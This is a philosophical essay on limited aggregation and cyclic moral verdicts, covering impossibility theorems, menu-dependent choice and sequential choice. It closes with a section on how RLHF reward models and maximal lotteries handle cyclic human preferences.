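Mann notes that John Broome and Michael Huemer defend full aggregation by arguing that the intuitions against it are unreliable. Someone might distrust these intuitions because nobody can picture a million headaches, and a person who tries to picture a billion will probably form much the same image. She will then react the same way to both numbers, which is what we would expect if the number of headaches didn't matter, but also if it mattered and she couldn't grasp it.

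One reply is that Voorhoeve's test of relevance doesn't require anyone to imagine the total, because it is applied to one person with a headache at a time. But this reply is convincing only to people who already see merit in comparing claims one by one.

Another reply is that six people are enough for a cycle if the threshold is 0.9. But then A beats C only if one claim of strength 100 defeats three claims of strength 81, which hardly anyone finds obvious. The verdict that A beats C is compelling only when the claims in C are far weaker than the claim in A, and then C usually has to include a great many people to defeat B. So the doubt about large numbers is serious, even though it doesn't show that the headaches should win.

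### Letting the strongest claim win

An agent who always satisfies the strongest claim saves one life rather than preventing a hundred serious injuries, or even ten million. She also prevents one serious injury rather than curing any number of headaches.

Even at this price, she doesn't always get a transitive ranking. Brown's rotating levels already showed this, and Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2009), in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, give an example that looks more like an ordinary conflict between poor and rich. They measure each person's loss by the difference between the square roots of her levels, which gives extra weight to the badly off. Three people have these levels:

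| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| *y* | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| *z* | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Between *x* and *y*, person 2 stands to lose 1 and person 3 about 0.25, so *x* wins. Between *y* and *z*, person 1 stands to lose 1 and person 3 about 0.88, so *y* wins. But between *x* and *z*, person 3 stands to lose about 1.13 while the others stand to lose 1 each, so *z* wins. Person 3's losses in the first two comparisons are each less than 1, but they add up to more than 1 in the third.

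Leximin has no such cycles, but it puts even the smallest gain to the worst-off person ahead of any gains to any number of better-off people.

### A chain of small steps

An agent can fix a boundary between grave and minor claims, add up the grave claims on each side, and use the minor ones only to break ties. This gives a transitive ranking in Mann's case, but she loses one of her verdicts, and the position of the boundary determines which. If serious injuries count as minor, no number of them can outweigh a death. If they count as grave, no number of headaches can outweigh a serious injury.

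The boundary has to fall somewhere, but harms can differ in strength by very small amounts. Suppose a series of harms starts with a death, at strength 100, and each later harm is 1 per cent weaker than the one before. After 688 steps, the harm is slightly weaker than a headache of strength 0.1. Wherever the boundary falls in this series, one person's harm takes priority over any number of harms that are only 1 per cent weaker.

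Death is a less natural place for the boundary than it may seem. Nobody is halfway between dying and surviving, but people who die lose different amounts. Someone who dies a week early loses far less than someone who dies at twenty, and the losses in between form a series of their own.

Part of this problem affects every complete and transitive ranking on which headaches never outweigh a death. For each harm in the series, ask whether some number of people facing it would outweigh one death:

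1. At the top, the answer is yes, because two deaths outweigh one. At the bottom, it is no.
2. So there is a first harm for which the answer is no. Call it the lesser harm, and the one just before it the greater harm.
3. Some group of people facing the greater harm outweighs the death, and the death ranks at least as high as any number of people facing the lesser harm.
4. By transitivity, that group ranks above any number of people facing the lesser harm.

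This argument does not assume a fixed boundary. With a fixed boundary, one person facing a harm just above it outweighs any number of people facing harms just below it. Other rankings might require a large group facing the greater harm, which leaves room for a less abrupt view.

### Bounded weights for numbers

Brown considers a view on which each additional person with the same claim adds less than the one before, so that their total weight can't exceed a certain bound. Suppose each additional claim counts for 0.2 per cent less than the previous one. The total for *n* people with claims of strength *s* is then

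*s* × 500 × (1 − 0.998ⁿ).

No group can count for more than 500 times a single claim, so headaches of strength 0.1 never add up to more than 50 and can't outweigh a death. A hundred serious injuries add up to about 907, so they do outweigh a death. The ranking from best to worst is B, A, C, which gives up the verdict of C over B.

This view has no boundary at which one person's claim defeats any number of slightly weaker ones, but the claims of a large enough group can still do so. Brown's example compares ten-minute headaches with nine-minute ones. If strength is proportional to length, the combined strength of any number of nine-minute headaches is less than 9 × 500, or 4,500. With these figures, 1,151 ten-minute headaches slightly exceed that total. The agent must therefore cure those 1,151 people rather than a billion people whose headaches are one minute shorter.

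A different bound would change the number 1,151 but not the result. Once the ten-minute headaches have more than nine-tenths of their maximum weight, no number of nine-minute headaches can outweigh them. The same is true of grave harms. Saving 2,000 people from death counts for about 49,088, while sparing any number of people a harm 98 per cent as bad counts for less than 49,000. This result seems at least as hard to accept as letting headaches outweigh a life.

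Bounded weights also allow the verdict to change when both groups grow in proportion. Two nine-minute headaches outweigh one ten-minute headache, yet 2,302 nine-minute headaches don't outweigh 1,151 ten-minute ones. Many people would expect the verdict to stay the same.

### The two tyrannies

Under *replication invariance*, a similar condition in economics, the ranking of two distributions stays the same if we replace each person with the same number of people at her level. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (Fleurbaey and Tungodden 2010) shows that anyone who accepts this condition must accept one of two tyrannies. Under the tyranny of aggregation, tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person. The tyranny of non-aggregation gives the worst-off person full priority, even when a tiny gain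 to her means large losses for any number of well-off people.

Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, sets out the theorem formally. No transitive ranking of distributions satisfies all five of these axioms:

- *Minimal non-aggregation*: There are a poverty level, a higher affluence level, a gain and a smaller loss such that giving the gain to the poorest person doesn't make things worse, even if it imposes the loss on any number of the richest people. She must remain the poorest and below the poverty level, and they must start above the affluence level and remain the richest.
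- *Minimal aggregation*: For at least one population size, a small enough loss to any one person doesn't make things worse if everyone else gains enough.
- *Replication invariance*, as above.
- *Weak Pareto*: If everyone is better off in one distribution than in another, the first is better.
- *Pigou–Dalton*: Moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one doesn't make things worse, provided that the first doesn't end up below the second.

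Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate the proof of a close variant in which the first two axioms say that the change makes things better, rather than just no worse. This lets them drop weak Pareto and replace transitivity with the weaker requirement that "better than" never forms a cycle. They also don't need Pigou–Dalton, because their priority axiom covers any gain to the poorest person, however small, as long as the loss to the richest is small enough. When they limit the axiom to gains above a minimum size, they bring Pigou–Dalton back.

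Suppose 100 people are at level 0 and 400 are at level 200. Suppose also that a gain of 3 to one of the poorest takes priority over a loss of 1 to each of the richest, however many there are. The agent can then improve the distribution by raising one poor person to 3 and lowering all 400 rich people by 1. If she does this for each poor person in turn, the poor end up at 3 and the rich at 100 after a hundred improvements.

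Now suppose there are just five people. In one distribution, one person is at 3 and four are at 100. In the other, the one is at 0 and the four are at 200. Suppose the second is better, since one person loses 3 and four gain 100 each. If we replace each person with a hundred people at the same level, replication invariance requires the same verdict. The two enlarged distributions are the last and first in the series, respectively, so the first is better than the last and the series forms a cycle.

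Each step looked harmless because each rich person lost only 1. But every rich person lost 1 a hundred times, while each poor person gained only once. In total, the poor gained 300 and the rich lost 40,000.

People who aren't theorists face this conflict too. *The tyranny puzzle in social preferences* reports a questionnaire study in which a majority of participants rejected both tyrannies, which makes it hard for them to hold consistent views about distribution.

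### Ways out of the theorem

A transitive ranking can give up replication invariance, the requirement that duplicating everyone in two distributions not change how they rank. The *geometric Gini* ranking gives the best-off person's level a weight of 1, the next person's a weight of 2, the next a weight of 4, and so on. The worst-off person's weight always exceeds everyone else's combined, so her gain can outweigh smaller losses to any number of others. But as Fleurbaey and colleagues show, this method ranks levels of 3 and 10 above levels of 5 and 5, by 16 to 15, and ranks the equal distribution higher, by 75 to 66, when there are two people at each level.

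Sakamoto examines gentler weights that fall by only about 1 per cent from each person to the next better-off person. Even these give almost no weight to most people in a large population. When they are applied to the square root of each person's level, a society with a million people at 100 ranks above one with a single person at 90, 999 at 100 and 999,000 at 300.

He also proves that, even without replication invariance, weak Pareto and a natural principle of aggregation are jointly incompatible with minimal non-aggregation. Under this principle, there is some fixed number of people whose large gains always justify one person's small loss, whatever the size of the population. The conflict disappears if the principle instead requires that a fixed *share* of the population gain.

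Sakamoto's proposal satisfies this weaker principle by combining average well-being with the total shortfall below a poverty line. If the shortfall has a weight of 0.2, a point of well-being below the line counts 3.5 times as much as a point above it in a population of ten, but 251 times as much in a population of a thousand. Adding people whom the choice doesn't affect can therefore change who should get help. With the same weight and a poverty line at zero, the ranking also lets one person fall from 0 to −100 so that everyone else can rise from 100 to 200, which is the result Sakamoto worries about.

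The other option Fleurbaey and colleagues explore for rankings is to keep replication invariance and give absolute priority to reducing the total shortfall below a fixed poverty line. This line resembles the boundary between grave and minor claims, except that it divides levels of well-being. The drawback is also similar, because a tiny gain to someone just below the line justifies bringing everyone else down from great affluence to the line.

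Asking which choices are permissible, instead of which outcomes are better, also doesn't solve the problem by itself. If an agent can choose any distribution in the series, each is forbidden because the next is available, and the last is forbidden because the first is available, so she has no permissible choice. She can avoid this by giving the poorest this kind of priority only when she has exactly two options. But if her choices must also satisfy contraction consistency, the impossibility returns. The three authors disagree about whether to accept that condition.

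### Leaving some options unranked

A transitive ranking need not be complete. Two options are *incommensurable*, in the sense used here, if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Some philosophers call some such pairs *on a par*, which they regard as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Either way, slightly improving one option need not make it better than the other. For instance, a person may find neither of two careers better, and still find neither better after the pay in one rises slightly.

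In a transitive ranking, any two of the verdicts in Mann's case imply the opposite of the third. Such a ranking therefore can't keep two of them and replace only the third with "neither is better". If it doesn't reverse any of the verdicts, it can keep at most one.

The obvious pairwise judgment to keep is that A is better than C. Suppose an agent accepts a fixed boundary but can't say whether serious injuries fall above or below it. She counts one option as better than another only if it ranks higher in both cases. From best to worst, the ranking is either A, C, B or B, A, C. A ranks above C in both, but the order of A and B differs, as does the order of B and C, so she counts neither option in those pairs as better.

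If she may choose any option that no alternative beats, she may save the life or prevent the injuries when all three options are available, but not cure the headaches. Her choices also satisfy contraction consistency. No rule for choosing from a cycle can achieve this attractive combination.

In return, she loses the verdicts that distinguished limited aggregation from always saving the life. She is permitted to save one person from death rather than prevent a hundred serious injuries or, in this example, even a hundred million. She is also permitted to prevent the injuries rather than cure any number of headaches. Her freedom to choose either way might also expose her to some money pumps.

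The same insensitivity to numbers arises in the chain of small steps. An incomplete ranking can avoid placing a group above any number of people whose harm is 1 per cent smaller. But it then needs a middle band of harms that can't outweigh a death in any number, even though a death doesn't outweigh a large enough number of them. Once neither side outweighs the other, adding more people who face the smaller harm can't settle the choice. Ordinary examples of incommensurability are much milder, since a large enough rise in pay will usually settle a choice between careers.

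Allowing an incomplete ranking doesn't avoid the theorem about the two tyrannies, because neither version assumes that every pair of distributions is ranked. An agent could decline to rank some neighbouring distributions between the first and the last against each other, but she would then have to deny that a gain of 3 to one of the poorest always takes priority over a loss of 1 to each of the richest.

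## What optimization needs and where these rules fail to supply it

Suppose an agent keeps all three verdicts in Mann's original case and accepts that no transitive ranking fits them. Whether she can still optimize depends on what optimizing means. She might give each option a *fixed score*, which is the same on every menu, and choose the option with the highest score. She might instead use a *menu score*, which can change when the menu does, and again choose the highest. Or she might compare options in pairs, without scores, and look for an *undefeated option*, one that no alternative defeats.

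### When a fixed score exists

A fixed score is convenient because the agent can calculate it for one option without knowing the alternatives, and machines usually learn this kind of score from pairwise verdicts. A cycle rules out fixed scores because they would give a transitive ranking.

A more general result also covers rules without cycles. Brandt and Harrenstein report that Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that a choice function fits a complete and transitive ranking if and only if it satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, divide this axiom into contraction consistency and an expansion condition. Suppose a larger menu contains every option on a smaller one, and the agent may choose at least one of those options from the larger menu. Under the expansion condition, she may then choose from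 the larger menu everything she may choose from the smaller one. For pairs, this is the same as Brown's expansion consistency.

When there are finitely many options, choosing by a ranking of this kind is equivalent to maximizing a fixed score. Suppose first that the agent maximizes a fixed score. An option with the top score on a large menu still has the top score after other options are removed, so contraction consistency holds. Any other option with the top score on the smaller menu ties with it and therefore also has the top score on the large menu, so the expansion condition holds too.

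Now suppose that her choices satisfy both conditions and that she may always choose something.

1. Say that X ranks at least as high as Y if she may choose X from {X, Y}.
2. Let X rank at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z. She may choose something from {X, Y, Z}. If she may choose Z, the expansion condition lets her choose Y, and if she may choose Y, it lets her choose X. Either way, she may choose X.
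3. By contraction consistency, she may then choose X from {X, Z}. So the ranking is transitive.
4. On any menu, contraction consistency ensures that whatever she may choose ranks at least as high as everything else. The expansion condition ensures that she may choose every option that ranks this high.
5. Each option's score is the number of options that it ranks at least as high as.

Any rule that keeps the three verdicts and always permits at least one option violates contraction consistency, so no such rule maximizes a fixed score. Menu-wide relevance maximizes no fixed score even in Mann's later case with 999 injuries, where there is no cycle. In that case, the rule requires the agent to choose B from all three options but C from {B, C}.

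In practice, Voorhoeve's redescription still produces a menu score. The ranking C⁺, B, A, C⁻ lets the agent assign the fixed numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1, but she has to check whether a life is at stake before she can look up the score for curing headaches.

Looking for an undefeated option is less demanding. Sen proved in 1971 that a choice function always selects exactly the undefeated options under some pairwise relation if and only if it satisfies contraction consistency and a weaker expansion condition. The expansion condition requires that if the agent may choose an option from each of two menus, she may also choose it from the two combined. As Kretz and Puppe note, every finite menu has an undefeated option if and only if the relation contains no cycle.

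An agent can optimize in this sense without a fixed score. The agent described earlier, who can't say whether serious injuries fall above or below a fixed boundary, finds both A and B undefeated. No fixed score fits her verdicts, because B would have to tie with both A and C while A scored higher than C. Under ARC, by contrast, every option in the menu {A, B, C} is defeated.

### Scores that depend on the menu

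Menu-wide relevance does supply a menu score. Mann observes that menu-wide reasons can be represented as adding to an option's value, and the agent as choosing the option with the highest value. Pairwise reasons cannot be represented this way.

If the agent has a complete list of options, the calculation is ordinary maximization. She goes through the list once to find the strongest claim to each option and again to add up the claims that count, so doubling the number of claims roughly doubles the work.

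Every choice function maximizes *some* menu score, though, because we can give the options it permits on each menu a score of 1 and the others 0. Even the official whose choice between injuries and headaches depends on street lamps maximizes such a score. The score is informative only if the agent can calculate it before she knows what to choose, as she can with the sum of relevant claims.

The Borda count, a voting rule, is a close parallel. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below that candidate. Kretz and Puppe imagine seven voters. Two rank the candidates *x*, *y*, *z*, two rank them *z*, *x*, *y*, and three rank them *y*, *z*, *x*. Then *y* wins with 8 points to 7 for *z* and 6 for *x*. If *z* withdraws and officials recount, *x* beats *y* by four votes to three. The majorities in this example also form a cycle, and recounting on each menu produces a winner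 every time but violates contraction consistency.

The officials could instead count points once, with every possible candidate included, and use those totals whoever is standing. That gives each candidate a fixed score, and *y* now beats *x* whether or not *z* stands. But the result between *x* and *y* now depends on how voters rank *z*. If the three voters who rank *y* first move *x* above *z*, *x* wins with 9 points to 8 for *y*, although no voter has changed how they rank *x* against *y*.

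An agent could make limited aggregation fixed in the same way, by drawing up a universal list of options and testing each claim once against the strongest claim on it. If the list includes A, she gives B a permanent score of 1,000, A 100 and C zero. She then prevents injuries rather than curing a million headaches, even when nobody's life is at stake. With a threshold of 0.005 and a strongest claim of 100, her rule in effect has a fixed cutoff at a strength of 0.5.

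### Comparing options two at a time

People with many options seldom score a complete list. They keep the best option found so far, compare it with the next one, and drop the loser. This works when each option has a fixed score. The next few examples show what happens under ARC, using Mann's original case and the same made-up strengths as before.

| First comparison | Winner | Next comparison | Final choice |
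|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | B and C | C |
| B and C | C | C and A | A |
| A and C | A | A and B | B |

In a three-option cycle, the option compared last always wins, because it defeats the winner of the first comparison. Whoever sets the order of comparisons can therefore make any of the three options win.

Searching for improvements one step at a time also fails. An agent who starts with A moves to B, then to C, then back to A, and continues without end because each move is an improvement by the agent's own rule. Under full aggregation, a search like this through finitely many options has to end, because every improvement raises the total.

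When one option defeats all the others, every order leads to it. In the case with 999 injuries, an agent always arrives at C. Pairwise relevance requires C, but menu-wide relevance requires B. So an agent who gets the same result from several orders may still have missed what her rule requires.

### Discarding options early

Suppose an organization divides its options between two offices. One office considers A and B, and forwards B. The other considers only C, and forwards it. Head office then chooses C from {B, C}. If it had seen all three options, menu-wide relevance would have required it to choose B.

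When the first office discarded A, it also removed the claim that would have stopped the headaches from counting. Yet the office seems to have done nothing wrong, since nobody would have chosen A from the full menu either.

Shortlists are safe if choosing from the shortlists gives the same result as choosing from the combined menu. This is *path independence*, which Charles Plott introduced in 1973. According to Kretz and Puppe, a rule is path independent exactly when it satisfies both contraction consistency and a condition named after Mark Aizerman. Under Aizerman's condition, removing only options that the agent may not choose never makes another option permissible. Since path independence requires contraction consistency, no rule that keeps the three verdicts can be path independent.

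This applies to Brown's rule too. Under that rule, the agent can remove options that are impermissible on the full menu without changing which others are permissible, but she can't safely remove an option just because it has lost on part of the menu. A is permissible when all three options are available, but the first office would drop it because it loses to B.

Path independence doesn't require a fixed score. The agent who is unsure about the boundary may choose the top option on either of her two rankings. Kretz and Puppe report that choices satisfy path independence exactly when they come from some collection of rankings in this way. So she can use shortlists, as long as each office forwards every option she may choose from its part of the menu.

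An agent who follows menu-wide relevance could attach a note to each shortlist, but this won't always prevent mistakes. If the first office forwards B and reports that a claim of strength 100 was at stake, head office will know to ignore the headaches. But if one office considers B and C while another considers A, the first will forward C because it doesn't yet know about the death. When A arrives, the headaches stop counting, and head office chooses A, even though the right answer was B, which the first office had already eliminated.

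In simple cases like this one, two rounds solve the problem. The offices first report their strongest claims, and each then totals its options using the strongest claim from anywhere in the organization. After the first round, every option has a score that stays fixed for the rest of the decision, so the offices can safely discard lower-scoring options. They need to agree on the full menu in advance.

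### How widely to list the options

That agreement may be hard to reach. Under menu-wide relevance with a threshold of 0.005, if there is a claim of strength 100 to any option, no claim below 0.5 to the other options counts in any comparison.

If a health department lists only B and C as uses for its spare budget, it should cure the headaches. Then an official points out that the same money could pay for one patient's life-saving operation, which is normally another department's responsibility. If the department adds this option, it should switch to preventing the injuries, even though it doesn't fund the operation and B and C haven't changed. Under full aggregation, adding an option can change the decision only if the new option is chosen.

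A defender could say that the menu consists of everything the department can do, whether or not its officials write it down. This makes the menu definite, but headaches would then almost never count against anything, because someone with a large budget can almost always spend it on saving a life somewhere. The threshold, which was supposed to move with the claims at stake, would in practice stay at 0.5. If the menu is narrower, headaches can count, but whether they do depends on how the organization has divided up its work.

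Pairwise relevance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Adding A to the list makes no difference in Mann's case with 999 injuries, but in her original case it still changes her rule's choice from C to B.

### Splitting a problem into parts

An agent can also simplify a large problem by splitting it into smaller choices and settling each separately. Under full aggregation, this is safe if the choices don't affect one another. The total for a week is the sum of the totals for each day, so making the best choice each day gives the best week.

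In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Joe Horton (2020) uses risky choices to argue that limited aggregation faces a problem. A simplified version of his argument has three cases. In the first, an agent can cure one person's headache by snapping her fingers, with a one-in-a-zillion chance that someone else dies, where "zillion" stands for some enormous number. It seems that she should snap, since people routinely take such risks, for instance when they drive to fetch someone an aspirin. In the second, snapping cures a zillion headaches but is certain to kill one random person out of a zillion others. Limited aggregation forbids her to snap in this case.

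In the third case, she walks down a corridor past a zillion buttons. Each button cures one headache and gives some other person one ticket in a lottery with a zillion tickets. At the end, someone draws a ticket, and its holder dies. Pressing any one button seems just like snapping in the first case, and pressing them all seems just like snapping in the second.

Wu (2021) shows in *Aggregation and Reductio* that the trouble with limited aggregation arises even without risk. He assumes that an agent should save 20 arms rather than one life, 20 fingers rather than one arm, and one life rather than any number of fingers. He also assumes that the first two verdicts hold for larger groups in the same proportion. In his example, Islands, the agent knows in advance that she will face three choices, each between two islands. No person lives on more than one island.

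| Day | She should save | She passes over |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |
| Total | 1 life, 40 arms, 1,600 fingers | 2 lives, 80 arms, 3,200 fingers |

By doing what she should each day, she saves half of what she could have saved. If she had faced a single choice between the two totals, she should obviously have chosen the larger.

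Suppose a life has a strength of 100, an arm 10 and a finger 1, with a threshold of 0.05, so that fingers count against arms but not against lives. The side she chooses wins by 400 to 200 on Monday, 1,600 to 800 on Tuesday, and 100 to 0 on Wednesday. The 3,200 fingers she passes over on Wednesday would add 3,200 to the other side if they counted, but they don't count against a life.

The verdict can change when she combines just two days. If Monday and Tuesday were a single choice, 2 lives and 80 arms would compete with 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. The fingers would stop counting because they would compete with a claim to life, so the first package would win by 1,000 to 400, even though both of its groups lose when each day is decided separately.

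In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart discusses this kind of reversal as one horn of a dilemma from another argument by Horton, who calls the dilemma fatal for limited aggregation. On the other horn, a view avoids the reversal but lets a losing group overtake a winning one even though the winning group has gained more and stronger claims. Hart denies that the dilemma is fatal.

### From single choices to sequences

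The conflict in Islands depends on three principles that link what an agent should do at one moment to what she should do over time. Wu separates them as follows:

- *Moral Equivalence*: If she must do something in a one-off choice, she must also do it when the same choice comes up in a series. The match has to be close, so her other choices must not change what this one achieves or whether she faces it.
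- *Individual Choices to Sequences*: If she must choose a certain way each time, she may choose the whole sequence.
- *Sequences to Outcomes*: If she may choose one sequence although another is available, she may also choose its outcome over the other's outcome in a single choice.

The first principle implies that she must save the arms on Monday, the fingers on Tuesday and the life on Wednesday. The second then implies that she may choose that sequence. The third then implies that she may choose the smaller package over the larger one when she faces them directly, which is absurd. Replacing "must" with "may" throughout gives a second version of the argument, and replacing "may" with "must" gives a third. Wu thinks defenders of limited aggregation have to reject all three versions.

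He first argues that other reasonable views also conflict with them. Suppose someone regards coffee and tea as on a par, so that adding a dollar to either doesn't make her prefer it to the other. On Monday she may choose tea over coffee with a dollar, and on Tuesday coffee over tea with a dollar. She then has a coffee and a tea, when she could have had both and two dollars. This counts against the version with "may" throughout.

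Wu objects to the version with "must" throughout by appealing to people's freedom to refuse large sacrifices. Perhaps someone already in great pain must accept one more second of it to spare a hundred people an hour each, but needn't accept decades of it to help any number of people in this way. Wu describes 20,000 seconds as about five and a half decades, but they come to about five and a half hours. It isn't clear that someone may refuse five and a half hours of pain when accepting it would spare two million people an hour each. Reaching five and a half decades would take about 1.7 billion steps, which would help more than 170 billion people, and intuitions about such numbers are unreliable.

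The version set out in the list is harder to refute. Its second principle is weaker than its counterpart in either of the other versions, and Wu's only example against it comes from Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A person wears a machine with a thousand settings of electric shock and gets $10,000 each time she turns it up by one. Each turn seems worth taking, but at the end she is in agony with ten million dollars and would rather have had neither. Wu grants that preferences like hers are much more controversial than limited aggregation, so an opponent could reject both and accept this version without the other two. Wu suspects that this would be ad hoc, but there is a good reason to treat this version separately. Someone who *must* choose as she does each time has no permissible way to avoid a bad result, whereas someone who *may* choose either way has only herself to blame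 if she combines her choices badly.

### Choosing day by day or planning ahead

Wu's deeper objection is that the principles mix two ways of thinking about choices over time. On the *Immediate Perspective*, the agent looks only at the effects of her present choice, including its effects on later options. On the *Planning Perspective*, she considers every outcome she could reach and picks a sequence of choices that leads to one of the best. Moral Equivalence makes sense from the first perspective and Sequences to Outcomes from the second, so an argument that uses both principles assumes that both perspectives apply to the same decision.

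Wu suggests that people assume this because the two perspectives agree in ordinary cases, so they never have to find out which one they are relying on. He says this agreement can be proved for finite decision problems with transitive pairwise choices. But transitivity isn't enough for an agent who considers only the people she can affect today. The bounded weights described earlier favour curing two nine-minute headaches over one ten-minute headache, but not 2,302 of the shorter ones over 1,151 of the longer ones. If she cures the two shorter headaches on each of 1,151 days, for different people each time, she ends up with the lower-ranked total. Splitting a decision into smaller ones is safe under full aggregation because each person's claim adds the same amount whoever else gets help.

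To defend the Immediate Perspective, Wu asks readers to imagine that they could improve David Attenborough's lunch next Sunday by snapping their fingers that day. Nothing they do before Sunday affects the lunch or their power to improve it, so the lunch gives them no reason to do anything on Monday. Similarly, the people at stake on Wednesday give the agent in Islands no reason to choose either way on Monday, so she should save the 40 arms. A single choice between the two packages, however, affects everyone, so everyone's claim bears on it.

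For the Planning Perspective, Wu changes the example. A friend who hates nature documentaries asks the agent to promise on Monday not to snap on Sunday. The promise wouldn't affect the lunch or the power, but the lunch still seems to be a reason not to make it. So a person's fate can sometimes bear on a choice that doesn't affect her, if the choice changes the agent's later reasons. Wu suggests that Monday's rescue might change those reasons in a similar way, but he only sketches this.

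Horton objects to both perspectives. On the Immediate Perspective, if the agent could also save the whole of either package at once on Monday, she should save the larger one. Without that option, she should make choices over three days that end in saving the smaller one. On the Planning Perspective, whether she should save lives or arms on Monday depends on whether she has a weak heart and may die after that day.

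Wu replies that each objection gets its force from the other perspective. Only someone who already thinks like a planner would find it absurd that the timing of choices matters, and only someone who looks just at the people affected today would find it absurd that a weak heart matters. This is a fair answer to someone who presses both objections together, but each perspective still has a drawback for an agent who wants to split up a problem. If she looks only at the people affected by each choice, the result depends on where she splits the problem, and if she thinks like a planner, she must think through the whole series before she makes the first choice.

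Planning may not lead to Wu's conclusion either. He says that a planner should save the larger package, but he compares only two of the eight plans that two options on each of three days allow. If two plans differ only on Monday, everyone on the other islands fares the same under both, so only Monday's claims are at stake, and the plan that saves the arms wins. The same holds for Tuesday and Wednesday. Any plan that departs from the daily winners therefore loses to a plan that switches one of those days to its winner, and the plan made up of all the daily winners loses to the larger package. Every plan loses to some other plan, so a planner who compares them in pairs still needs a rule for choosing from a cycle.

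Menu-wide relevance would give the planner one, although Mann states its test only for options that help different people, and these plans help some of the same people. With the strengths used above, each plan has an alternative that saves a life, so the fingers never count. Saving one life and 120 arms then has the highest total, 1,300. The two packages that Wu compares score less, 1,000 for the larger package and 500 for the daily winners, so the planner should choose neither.

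## Training on cyclic verdicts and choosing by lottery

A developer who wants an AI system to follow limited aggregation, but can't write down strengths and thresholds for every case, could collect verdicts on pairs of options and train the system on those. Companies that build language models already do something similar, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers use these judgments to fit a *reward model*, which gives each response a single number, and then adjust the language model to make responses with high numbers more likely.

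Mann's original case is a hard test for it. Suppose judges who accept limited aggregation always give the same three verdicts: they choose B (preventing injuries) over A (saving a life), C (curing headaches) over B, and A over C.

### One score for each option

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option X has a score *r*(X), and the chance that a judge picks X over Y depends only on the difference between their scores:

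P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(X) − *r*(Y)))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing the sum of log(1 + e^(−*d*)) over all the verdicts, where *d* is the winner's lead over the loser.

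In Mann's case, the three leads are *r*(B) − *r*(A), *r*(C) − *r*(B) and *r*(A) − *r*(C). Like the margins under full aggregation, they must add up to zero. If the judges see each pair equally often, training minimizes the sum of log(1 + e^(−*d*)) over the three leads. The graph of this function curves upwards everywhere, so for a given total of the leads, the sum is smallest when the leads are equal. Since they add up to zero, each lead must be zero, and A, B and C get the same score. The model therefore gives every verdict a 50 per cent chance, even though the judges always gave the same verdict on each pair, and more data of the same kind won't change this.

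This is an instance of a general result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that if each response can have any score, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by how often they would beat a randomly drawn alternative, which gives the same ranking as the Borda count. In a symmetric cycle of three, each option wins half its contests, so all three tie.

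The scores differ if the judges compare one pair more often than the others, but this is no improvement. If they compare A with B twice as often as each other pair, the best fit puts B about 0.42 above C, and C about 0.42 above A. The model then gets one verdict right and two wrong, and it ranks curing headaches above saving a life. If they instead compare A with C twice as often, the ranking is A, B, C. So the option the system learns to favour depends on how often the judges happen to compare each pair.

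Small differences between scores can matter once engineers train the language model on them. Training usually rewards high scores but penalizes the model for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the response's score and β controls how strongly training favours high scores. If β is 50, a lead of 0.1 makes a response about 148 times as likely relative to its rival as before.

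In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons from an imaginary population. When the population's preferences over red, green and blue formed a cycle, the RLHF-trained model always answered green, although the preferences supported green no more than red or blue.

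Their other experiment had no cycle. Three of five voters ranked blue first, red second and green third, while the other two ranked red first, green second and blue third. With only red and blue available, RLHF chose blue, as the majority did. With green included, it chose red, because red beat green in all five rankings and so won more comparisons overall. So even when a trained system gives each option a fixed score, options it would never choose can change its choice by influencing those scores during training.

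However, a reward model scores a response *to a prompt*, and the prompt can list the available options. Curing headaches can then have one score when the alternative is saving a life and another when the alternative is preventing injuries, so the model can fit all three verdicts. This is a learned version of the menu score. But verdicts on pairs don't determine the scores when all three options are available. To train those scores, the developer must show the judges the whole menu and ask which of two options on it is better. Judges who believe in menu-wide relevance will rank B first, A second and C last, which a reward model can fit easily, but judges who believe in pairwise relevance will give the same cyclic verdicts as before.

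### An unbeaten lottery

A developer who wants to keep the cycle can train a model on the comparisons without reducing them to scores for single options. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one such method, the General Preference Model, which represents each response by a list of numbers and calculates a score for each *pair*. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score. In a simple version, the options are placed on a clock face, and one beats another if it is less than half a turn clockwise from it. Options at twelve, four and eight o'clock then form a cycle.

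The developer still needs a way to choose when every option loses to another. One idea is to choose at random, with probabilities such that no alternative beats the mixture on average. Let M(X, Y) be the margin by which X beats Y, with a minus sign if X loses. A *maximal lottery* gives each option X a probability *p*(X) such that, for every option Y,

Σ *p*(X) M(X, Y) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all the options X. If no single option beats the lottery, no other lottery does either, because another lottery's margin is just an average of the margins of its options. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists for any finite menu. It is the best way to play a game in which two players each name an option and the loser pays the winner the margin.

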